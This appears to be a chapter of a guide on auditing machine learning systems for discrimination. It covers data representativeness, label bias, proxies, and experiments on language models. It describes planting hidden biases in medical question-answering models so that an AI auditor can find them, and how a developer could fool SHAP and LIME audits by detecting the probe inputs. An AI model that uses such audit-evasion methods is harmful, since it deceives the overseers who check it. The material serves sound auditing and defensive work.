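The simplest check is to compare the people in the training data with the people the model will judge. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male, although hospitals would use the model for both sexes. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) attributes a kidney injury algorithm's poor performance on women to sex imbalance in the training data.

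*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) offers a single score for comparisons of this kind, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the data and its share of the reference population. If half of all applicants are women but only 20% of the records describe women, the distance is 30 percentage points. A team should also look at each group separately, because a single score can hide the absence of a small group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants and is missing from the data, that adds only two points to the distance.

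Data can have the right mix of groups and still leave out relevant people. The ICO (2023) points out that a lender never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its repayment records therefore cover only the people whom earlier loan officers approved.

A group's representation in the training data may matter less than many people assume. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data and tested the models on people from both groups. On Adult, a set of American census records used to predict high incomes, the true positive rate was 8 points lower for women than for men. Removing 80% of the women's training records widened the gap to only 9 points, and removing all of them widened it to 21. In five of eight comparisons across seven datasets, even removing the whole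 group made no statistically significant difference.

This result is plausible when the inputs predict the outcome the same way for both groups. It would not hold for the bank in the ICO's example, where women's repayment patterns differ from men's. In a large dataset, a fifth of the records may also be enough to learn from.

### What the label records

For each label, the team should be able to state what event it records, who assigned it and what instructions they had. The ICO advises developers to ask whether they can observe the thing they want to predict. Nobody can directly observe whether someone is a "good employee", so a developer has to use a proxy such as sales figures or performance reviews.

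Alderman and colleagues want the documentation of health datasets to flag labels at high risk of bias. These include labels that depend on one person's discretion and labels that use one quantity as a proxy for another. For example, a well-known American health-risk algorithm was biased because it used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care.

The way experts settle their disagreements also affects the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the data. When the specialists resolved disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote, the same model made 30% fewer errors. However, agreement is weaker evidence against prejudice than against carelessness, because assessors can share a prejudice.

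### Whether label errors differ by group

A low overall error rate can hide errors that mostly affect one group. One way to check for this is to have new assessors relabel a random sample without knowing the original labels or each person's group.

Suppose the employer with the resume screener draws 100 men and 100 women at random from the applicants whom managers rejected. Assessors who do not know the applicants' sex judge 10 of the men and 30 of the women to be suitable. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 31, so the managers probably rejected suitable women more often. The employer should also relabel some accepted applicants, in case the managers were too generous to men.

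Blind relabelling has its own defeaters. A resume with the name deleted can still reveal an applicant's gender by listing a women's college, and the assessors may undervalue the same things the managers did. A resume may also understate what someone can do because an earlier employer denied them experience.

Random sampling is important when checking labels for prejudice. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) supports a claim that labels are correct, in its example for images of traffic signs, by using an automatic method to flag suspicious labels for a person to check. The method, confident learning, looks for labels that a model's predictions strongly contradict. This finds accidental errors efficiently, but a model trained on prejudiced decisions may predict those decisions very well, and the method would then not flag them.

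A team can also compare the label with a second outcome whose errors have a different cause. If managers gave a group of men and women the same score, and the women later do better on a blind-marked work test, the managers probably underrated the women. The employer can make this comparison only for people who took the test, and they may not include anyone it rejected.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a statistical check that needs no outside evidence. It is based on the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Their measure is high when a model ranks people less reliably within the disadvantaged group, or has more trouble ranking that group's positives above the other group's negatives. In tests, the measure rose when they deliberately corrupted labels. But accurate labels can also be harder to predict for one group, for instance because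 its medical records are sparser. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right, so a high value does not prove bias, but it is a reason to relabel a sample.

This work is worth the effort because biased labels can do a lot of damage. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of women's positive labels in the Adult data to negative, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 8 to 21 points, as much as it did when they removed every woman from the data. The same change increased the gap from 1 point to 9 in a set of chest X-rays, even though the data were nearly balanced, with men making up 54% of the patients.

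In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the labels corrupted, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs, so they are weak grounds for excluding anyone, but they suggest that a team should check a group's labels before collecting more.

### How well the inputs reveal the protected attribute

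To look for proxies, a team can train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs and test it on held-back records. The team should compare the result with chance. In Folktables, another census dataset, 89% of the people are white, so a classifier that always answers "white" is right 89% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Ceccon and colleagues ran this test on all eight combinations of dataset and attribute. The table also gives the gap in true positive rates for a model trained on the original labels, and for one trained after they changed all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative.

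| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap, original labels | Gap, all positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 point | 48 points |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 15 |
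| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 9 |

Biased labels did the most harm where the proxies for group membership were strongest. Strong proxies allow a model to distinguish the group with low labels and reject its members. If the proxies are weak, the model cannot separate the groups well, so the bias lowers the true positive rate for both.

The X-ray row shows that a strong proxy does not by itself amount to discrimination. A classifier can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly from the images, but with the original labels the gap was only one point. A high AUC means that a model could use the information, and only tests of the model can establish whether it does. A low AUC is more reassuring if the classifier is at least as powerful as the planned model, because a simple classifier can miss a complicated combination of inputs that a neural network would find.

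To find which inputs were proxies for the protected attribute, Ceccon and colleagues removed the input most correlated with it, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until the classifier could predict the attribute no better than chance. Retraining at each step matters because several weakly correlated inputs can together still reveal the attribute. On the Adult data, biased labels did less harm as the proxies got weaker.

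The team then has to decide whether it can justify using each strong proxy in the decision. The ICO gives the example of a model that links creditworthiness to correct capitalisation in loan applications, which may penalise people with dyslexia.

### The Irish census study

A related method checks whether a protected attribute adds information about the outcome once a model has the legitimate inputs. *Within Binary Classification Algorithms* (Byrne, Caffrey and Le, 2023) applies this method to a 10% sample of the 2016 Irish census. From the 491,122 people in the sample, the researchers kept one person per household, limited ages to 30 to 64 and dropped people with missing data, which left 113,617.

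The outcome was whether someone owned or rented their home, as an indicator of wealth. The main input was whether the person's occupation was manual, and the protected attributes were sex and ethnicity, recorded as Irish or non-Irish. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the outcome, the main inputs and the protected attributes.
2. Check for missing data, unbalanced groups and inputs that closely track each other.
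3. Predict the outcome from the main inputs alone.
4. Add the protected attributes. If they still matter, the researchers call the bias "problematic".
5. Predict a main input from the outcome and the protected attributes. If the protected attributes matter here, the input is a "problematic" proxy.

The researchers specified 13 models, using logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Some models included interactions, such as between sex and ethnicity, and others covered a single subgroup, such as non-Irish women. One model predicted whether the answer about home ownership was missing. To judge how much each input mattered, the researchers used several techniques, including one that shuffles an input's values and measures how much worse the predictions become.

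Byrne, Caffrey and Le report that the concern about ethnicity was consistent across models, but their short paper omits the detailed results, so a reader cannot tell how large the effect was or whether occupation was a strong proxy.

The finding also does not establish discrimination. Many non-Irish residents may have arrived recently and had less time to buy a home, and the models included neither length of residence nor income. With more than 113,000 people, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The method is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for certifying that data is free of bias.

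### Combinations with too few cases

A dataset can contain many women and many disabled people but hardly any disabled women. Byrne and colleagues mention *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a 1976 case in which the plaintiffs alleged discrimination specifically against black women, which neither race nor sex alone could describe.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and a systematic count would show which have no images.

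A large dataset can still contain very few people with a particular combination of attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status give 80 combinations, so 5,000 records contain an average of about 62 people for each. But if 2% of the people belong to one ethnic group, 10% are disabled and the attributes are independent, the expected number of disabled women from that group in one of four equal age bands is about one. The team cannot learn much about such women or test a model's error rate for them. It can collect more records, merge some categories or exclude the combination from its claim. Merging can hide a group that the model treats badly, because the group's results are combined with those of others in a broad category such as "other".

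### Data requirements in AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Its third stage concerns data, and developers begin it by writing four kinds of requirements, which also suit a fairness case.

| Requirement | What it specifies | Possible version for the resume screener |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the setting of use | Resumes are for developer posts like those the employer now fills |
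| Completeness | Which conditions the data must cover | Both sexes appear in every age band, with and without career gaps |
| Accuracy | How correct the records and labels must be | Blind relabelling finds similar error rates for men and women |
| Balance | How the cases must be distributed | There are enough suitable women to estimate their true positive rate |

The requirements cover the data for developing the model, the developers' own test data and a separate verification set. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the verification set to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and to hide the details of the set from the model's developers.

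The main claim of the data argument is that all of this data is sufficient, and two further claims support it. The first is that the requirements are good enough to make an acceptable model possible, with a written justification as evidence. The second is that the data meets the requirements. This second claim has four parts, one for each kind of requirement, and each part has its own validation results as evidence. A log of how the team collected, processed and supplemented the data provides the context.

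Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. They therefore use the data argument as a reason for confidence in the claim that the finished model meets those requirements. For the screener, blind relabelling can support the warrant that "suitable" means the same for women as for men, but the employer still has to measure its true positive rates.

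### Data cards and other documentation

Often one organisation collects the data and another trains the model, so the second depends on the first's documentation. One form of documentation is a data card, a structured summary of a dataset's contents, origins and intended uses. For health data, the most thorough guidance is the STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues developed with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Eighteen of the recommendations cover documenting datasets and 11 cover using them.

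Under these recommendations, dataset creators should describe which groups the data contains, which are missing and how people's attributes were recorded. They should also document possible bias in the labels and any differences in missing data between groups. Developers should explain why the data represents the intended patients, and report any relevant attribute they used as an input, proxy or label.

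Existing formats do not cover all of this. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the documentation recommendations into 51 items and compared them with five formats. Healthsheet, a format for health data, covered 29 items and Data Card covered 16. None of the five covered bias introduced by labelling. This is a serious omission, given how much harm biased labels did in the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues. The researchers also found 260 completed documents, of which only 18 described health datasets. The work involved may be one reason there are so few, since their own Healthsheet took more than 15 people over two months.

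Published studies often omit even basic demographics. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% gave no ethnic breakdown and 31% gave no gender data. Among the American studies, the figures were 44% and 23%. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers, found that only 21.4% reported any demographic information and 5.5% reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. *Evaluating Diversity in Open Photoplethysmography Datasets* cites a finding that fewer than 7% of the datasets on PhysioNet, a repository of physiological data, include age, sex, race and ethnicity together.

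When an attribute is missing from a dataset, a developer cannot tell from the gap alone whether the data exists. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets* recommends that documentation distinguish between attributes that nobody collected, attributes that the creators collected but did not release, and attributes that they left out for ethical reasons. The developer would then know whether it is worth asking for access.

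### When the protected attribute is missing

Nearly all of these checks require each person's protected attributes, which many organisations do not have. The British government's report *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* describes practical, ethical and regulatory obstacles to collecting them. About 15% of records in England's emergency care dataset lack a valid ethnicity, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*. The clinic records studied in *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records* gave race for only 1.4% of patients and sexual orientation for 2.5%. Ireland's Central Statistics Office audited public datasets and found none that recorded sexual orientation.

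Sometimes the law makes this examination harder by restricting what data can be collected. American lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*).

**Voluntary collection.** Asking people directly is usually the most accurate method, and Alderman and colleagues recommend self-reported attributes wherever possible. The main problem is that some people will not answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose 400 women state their sex and the screener shortlists 160 of them, or 40%. If another 100 women did not answer, the rate for all 500 could be between 32% and 52%. An employer can reduce refusals by explaining why it is asking and keeping the answers away from the people who make hiring decisions.

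**Inference from names and addresses.** Frazer Nash's *Technical study on the feasibility of using proxy methods for bias monitoring* reviews methods for estimating attributes that British organisations do not hold. The best-known American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates the probability that a person with surname s in area g belongs to racial group r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / the sum of the same product over all groups

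Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and an area is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in 10,000 white Americans. The odds that someone with that surname in that area is Black rather than white are 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, which is a 27% chance.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which isn't true when relatives live near each other. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) adds that the method reportedly works less well for younger people, and that its broad categories can hide groups with distinct experiences. According to *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, medical data often reveals sex and age fairly accurately, but race and ethnicity much less so.

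Even an accurate method of inferring race can badly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a method labels 1,000 of 10,000 people as Black, of whom 700 are Black, and 9,000 as white, of whom 8,550 are white, so it is right for 92.5% of people. If a lender approves 50% of white and 30% of Black applicants, and the labelling errors are unrelated to approval, the approval rates are 49% for those labelled white and 36% for those labelled Black. The measured gap is 13 points instead of 20. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for regression, where the estimated effect for each labelled group is a mixture of the true groups' effects.

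The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they depend on where people live. Suppose the overall approval rates stay the same, but the lender approves 50% of the Black applicants whom the method labels white, perhaps because they live in richer areas, and only 20% of the white applicants whom it labels Black. The measured gap is then 33 points. Studies of real mortgage data have found errors in both directions, so an auditor cannot assume that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

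If race is inferred partly from postcode and postcode is also an input to the model, a proxy test will find a strong link between postcode and inferred race, even if postcode is only weakly related to the applicants' actual race. A team that relies on inference should ask a random sample of people for their real attributes, measure how the inference errors vary with the outcome, and report a range for the gap between groups.

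A **trusted third party** can hold the protected attributes and match them to the employer's records. The employer would receive only totals for each group, not any individual's ethnicity. This protects privacy better than an internal database, but the third party must still ask people for their attributes or infer them, and either method can introduce errors. Matching can add more, for instance if women who changed their surname on marriage are harder to find. If the third party withholds small totals to protect individuals' identities, the employer cannot check the smallest groups.

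## Experiments that alter the training data or the model's internals

Examining the training data can show that a model could learn to discriminate, but not whether it will. To find out, researchers change one thing and measure the effect. They can alter the data and train a new model, or alter the numbers inside a trained model while it runs.

### When a model exaggerates a correlation

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English learners, defines bias amplification as the gap between groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in its training data. The managers in the career-gap example hired 80% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 40 points. The model without a gender column selected 90% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 50 points, so it amplified the bias by 10 points. The model with the column selected every man and no women, a gap of 100 points, so it amplified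 the bias by 60 points.

The cut-off causes those 60 points, because everyone of the same sex gets the same score. Giving the model more information about each applicant would weaken this effect. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the most accurate possible classifier may have to amplify bias if its inputs distinguish the outcomes less well than the base rates do.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made an influential early measurement of bias amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but the model labelled only 16% of the cooks in new photographs as men. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. Across 212 activities, the average shift towards the majority gender was 5 percentage points, and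 it was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to bring the gender ratio for each activity closer to its training value. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the training ratio is a questionable target when the records reflect prejudice. If 80% of men and 40% of women were selected in the training records, a hiring model that selected at the same rates would still discriminate, even with zero amplification.

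Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that Zhao's measure mixes different kinds of amplification and fails to account for how common each group is. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used the corrected measure in an experiment where they could set the strength of the correlation between group and label. They randomly divided the classes in standard image collections into positive and negative, then inverted some of the images. Inverted and normal images served as the two groups. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion helped to predict the label even though it was unrelated to the object in the picture.

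| What Hall and colleagues varied | Effect on amplification |
|---|---|
| Strength of the correlation | None without a correlation; consistent amplification at intermediate strengths |
| Size of the model | Higher for the smallest and the largest models than for those in between |
| Amount of training data | Fell with more data beyond a certain point, but was also low with very little data |
| Length of training | Strongest early on, then declined, with a slight rise at the end |
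| Ease of recognising the group | Positive mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class |

The last row helps explain some of the others. Early in training, a model learns whichever signal reduces its errors fastest, and inversion is easier to detect than the difference between two kinds of object. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the object was the group, the model dampened the bias early in training instead of amplifying it.

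This finding is a concern for resume screeners because a resume often reveals its owner's sex clearly, while programming ability is much harder to judge from it. Hall and colleagues suggest considering amplification when choosing the model's size and training settings, because the setting that gave the best accuracy did not give the least amplification. A team that tunes only for accuracy may therefore get more amplification than necessary. However, their experiments covered only images, with two groups and yes/no labels.

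### Bias experiments on language models

Researchers can't control the correlations in the vast text collections that language models learn from, but they can follow a model as it trains. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined 92 saved versions of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, along with versions of another model. Social biases appeared very early, as the models acquired basic language ability, and changed little afterwards. During that early period, the models' biases also became more closely correlated with those in the training text.

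Later training can move a model away from its data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) asked successive versions of the OLMo 3 model to write stories about people with a given job and education. Each later stage of training made the model more likely to write about a woman. Women were overrepresented compared with the American workforce, except in heavily male jobs. One of the fine-tuning datasets contained 7.7% more female than male words, a surplus the paper describes as too small to explain the effect. Counting gendered words in the training data would therefore have predicted this model's behavior poorly.

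Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead planted a bias of known strength. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which learns from preferences between pairs of answers to score new ones. Gaebler and colleagues used 400 pairs of answers that recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Whenever the preferred answer went against the gender stereotype, they switched the preference with probability 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. They trained reward models on each version of the data, used them to select answers to 2,000 hiring questions, and trained language models on the selected answers.

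With ordinary neural reward models, the more preferences the researchers switched, the more stereotyped the job recommendations became. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the researchers had introduced it only in hiring. A team that suspects the training data for one task is biased should therefore also test related tasks.

The planted bias had little effect when the reward came from a rubric, a weighted list of separately scored behaviours. One item penalised treating comparable people differently, but no item recorded which gender benefited, so the reward model could hardly learn to prefer stereotypes. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because Gaebler and colleagues fitted it on 200 altered pairs and unaltered preferences from other tasks, but trained the neural reward models on all 400 altered pairs.

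Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, apply the same idea to models that learn from past human evaluations, and report that this reduced disparities between groups and improved the selected cohorts. An employer could score each resume on expert-written criteria and train the screener only on those scores. The verb "executed" would then not directly influence the screener, though the scores could still favour men.

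Language models also increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They had it complete the opening words of real biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they tested how well the model recognised the profession in real biographies of men and women. A score based on the squared gaps between the true positive rates for men and women rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model increasingly favoured women when recognising nurses and men when recognising professors.

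Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow while a model appears to improve, since perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 16.07 to 10.55. But they measured perplexity on each round's training text, which the model had largely written itself and could probably predict more easily. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%. The first round supports their argument better, because the bias score had already reached 15.84 while the MMLU score had barely changed. Bias also did not keep growing in every setting. When the model wrote whole biographies after reading a few examples, the bias score peaked at 18.82 in the second round and was back to 13.45 by the fifth.

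All such experiments need a matched baseline. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), a study of job recommendation models, compares two fine-tuned large models with a smaller original model because the researchers had not tested the large original. The paper acknowledges that these comparisons combine the effects of fine-tuning and size. In one comparison with a matched baseline, the bias score changed by −0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.002), so the change could easily be due to chance.

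### Planting a bias to check the tests

If a team finds no discrimination, either there is none or its tests were too weak to detect it. The team can investigate the second possibility by planting a bias of known size:

1. Copy the training data and alter it to match a specific defeater, for example by changing 20% of suitable women's labels to "unsuitable".
2. Train a model on the altered copy with the usual procedure, and confirm that it has learned the bias.
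3. Give the testers a mixture of altered models and controls, without telling them which is which.
4. Record how many of the altered models they flag, and how many controls they flag by mistake.
5. Repeat with weaker biases until the testers start to miss them.

A model trained on the original data makes a poor control because it may already discriminate. For tests that compare groups, the team can create a control by randomly shuffling the test applicants' recorded sex, which removes any real link between recorded sex and the model's decisions.

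The labels for the second step must be free of the planted bias, or a model that has learned the bias will look accurate. Ceccon and colleagues kept their test data unaltered for this reason when they measured the effects of biased labels. They also used planted biases to check their methods for examining data, for example by adding an artificial input whose correlation with the protected attribute ranged from about 0 to 1. Each measure responded to the kind of bias it was meant to detect.

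A simple calculation can partly predict whether testers would detect a planted bias. Suppose the bias lowers the screener's true positive rate for women to 70%, while the rate for men stays at 80%. With 100 suitable men and 50 suitable women, a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. With ten times as many of each, it would do so about 99% of the time. An experiment can also show things this calculation leaves out, such as whether the testers think to compare the right groups.

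The result can serve as part of a warrant. A team's finding of no gap is much stronger evidence if the same testers found nine out of ten planted gaps of five points.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained language models that answer medical questions to have one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training data also contained cases without the relevant attribute, paired with the ordinary answer, so that a model would not, for example, recommend low doses to everybody. An AI auditor then investigated 163 models and tried to describe each one's bias. It was most successful with race and least successful with age.

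A test that finds a planted race bias may therefore miss a planted age bias, even in the same kind of model. The auditor also began with ten answers from cases where the bias was present, an advantage that real auditors often lack.

Planted biases can also be unrealistic. Wang and colleagues found that some training methods damaged a model's medical knowledge or left odd patterns in its writing, which can change how easily an auditor finds the bias. To reduce these side effects, they averaged the altered model's weights with those of the original. When the altered model made up 80% of the average, the bias was about as strong as before, and averaging also recovered much of the lost medical accuracy. In a resume screener, a realistic planted bias should also act through proxies such as career gaps, because one that depends on an explicit gender column would be too easy to find.

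### What a model encodes

A neural network processes each input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Probing tests whether a protected attribute can be predicted from these activations. The researcher freezes the trained model, runs people's records through it, and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from some people's activations, and tests it on the rest.

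Probing results need a baseline, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about its inputs. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) has a useful design. It probes each layer of three language models before and after training them to recognise occupations, and compares the results with those from copies that started from random weights.

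A model can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose one activation in a screening model's last layer tracks programming skill and another tracks gender, and the final score is twice the first plus zero times the second. A probe will detect gender even though gender does not affect any decision.

### Race in chest X-rays

*Reading Race* (Gichoya et al., 2021) reported that AI models can easily predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which clinical experts cannot easily do. This held for several kinds of image and many datasets. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model given only X-rays ignores race.

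To study whether models that detect disease use demographic information, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. They froze each model and measured how well its internal features predicted age, race and sex. They also compared how often the models missed disease in different groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in models detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in models detecting a collapsed lung.

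These correlations suggest that the models used demographic information, but they do not prove it, because a training method could increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that models' underdiagnosis of Black patients tends to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. It also cites a study in which models for a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs, which would make it unlikely that the disease models relied much on racial shortcuts.

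*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points to a different cause, the single cut-off that a model applies to everyone. Suppose a model ranks patients equally well within two groups but gives everyone in one group a slightly higher score. The AUC is the same for both groups because it depends only on the ranking within each group. But with a shared cut-off, healthy people in the higher-scoring group get false alarms more often.

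The study's results fit this explanation. None of its 299 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 259 had a significant difference in false positive rates at one hospital and 140 did at another. Balancing the data by race in the first stage of training did not reduce the gap. The median difference was 9.6 points with balanced data and 8.9 with the natural data. It was still 9.3 points when the first stage was skipped, leaving the image-processing part of the model with random weights. So the gap did not depend on what that part had learned about race, though the final classifier could still have picked up differences between groups. A separate cut-off for each racial group could close the gap, but the hospital would then have to use race in its decisions, which may be unlawful.

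A more direct way to test whether a model's encoding of demographic information affects its underdiagnosis gaps is to erase that information from its internal features and measure the gaps again. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) does this for chest X-ray models.

### Corrected models at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct their models during training. Some methods gave more weight to groups with few patients or high error rates, similar to the reweighting that Amsterdam tried on its welfare-fraud model. Others penalised a model if a second network could recover the patient's group from its features. These methods worked well on X-rays from the same source as the training data. For example, the rate at which the original models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. The best corrected models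 nearly closed that gap while ranking patients about as accurately as before. However, for recognising healthy X-rays, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, the kind of conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues predicted.

The improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute. In five of them, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on new data, and in three more, the relationship was positive but weak. One model for recognising healthy X-rays declared sick men and sick women healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart at Stanford, where its training data came from. On the Boston data, the gap was 3.2 points, because the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

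Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, so probing for this information may help choose between models when no data from the new site exists. But a hospital that relies on another hospital's fairness result faces an undercutting defeater, because the result may not hold for its own patients. The best response is to repeat the test on those patients.

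### Input attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. The simplest approach replaces one input with a reference value and records how much the score changes. The career-gap model gives an applicant with a gap a 46% chance of being hired. Replacing "gap" with "no gap" raises this to 68%, so the gap lowers the applicant's chance by 22 percentage points.

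This is harder when inputs interact. Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 40 if they have both a career gap and part-time work, and 80 otherwise. Removing either one raises the score by 40 points, so their separate contributions add up to 80, twice the effect of removing both. Shapley values, which the popular method SHAP estimates, avoid this double counting by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here, the first input added has no effect and the second lowers the score by 40 points, so each gets an average contribution of −20.

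Attribution can show that a model uses an input, but somebody still has to recognise the input as a proxy. In the career-gap model, gender has no attribution because it is not an input. If forty verbs each shift the score by half a point, none will look important, but together they can lower an applicant's score by 20 points. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also points out that attribution explains individual decisions and does not compare groups.

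A dishonest developer can manipulate the results of these methods. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites work on adversarial attacks against SHAP and LIME, another widely used method. Both methods query a model with altered inputs, many of which do not resemble any real applicant, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. A developer could add a component that recognises such inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real applicants. The attribution report would then describe the harmless rule. An assurance case that relies on attribution should include evidence that the auditor tested the same model the employer uses, with inputs that the model could not distinguish from real applications.

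### Removing an internal direction

Researchers can also change the model's activations. In many language models, a concept such as gender corresponds roughly to a direction, a fixed pattern of change across the activations. If removing the gender direction changes a decision, this is evidence that the model was using information about gender.

Iterative nullspace projection builds on probing. As *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the researcher trains a classifier to predict gender from the activations, uses the classifier's weights as the gender direction, and removes that direction. Repeating these steps removes further directions that still reveal gender.

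Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a gentler method that moves everyone to a neutral midpoint. They averaged a model's activations over texts about men and over texts about women, and took the difference between the averages as the gender direction u, after rescaling it and setting its length to 1. The midpoint b is halfway between the two averages along that direction. For each new activation v, the method computes

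v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u is the position of v along the gender direction. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for men and (1, 1) for women. Ignoring the rescaling, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 2. An applicant with the activation (1.4, 5) moves to (2, 5). Every other applicant also gets a 2 in the first position, while the second number stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every layer and for every word or word fragment.

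The researchers tested the method on hiring decisions. Each model received resumes that differed only in signs of race or gender, as in paired resume audits, together with an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, this instruction almost eliminated the gaps in interview rates between groups. The gaps returned, reaching up to 12 percentage points, when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. This effect persisted when the researchers removed phrases about diversity from one company's description, so such language does not fully explain it.

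The researchers could edit the internals of four open models. Removing the race and gender directions from these models reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. The researchers had found these directions using a separate set of artificial texts, but the edit reduced racial gaps even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. This suggests that the directions represented more than particular names. An earlier study by Nguyen and Tan reduced racial bias by only about half, and its method did not transfer well between prompts.

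The edit also lowered MMLU scores, by less than half a point for two models but by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B, so it must have affected more than race and gender. In early trials, setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. A team that uses this method should remove a few random directions as a comparison, to check that the gap does not shrink merely because the model is working less well.

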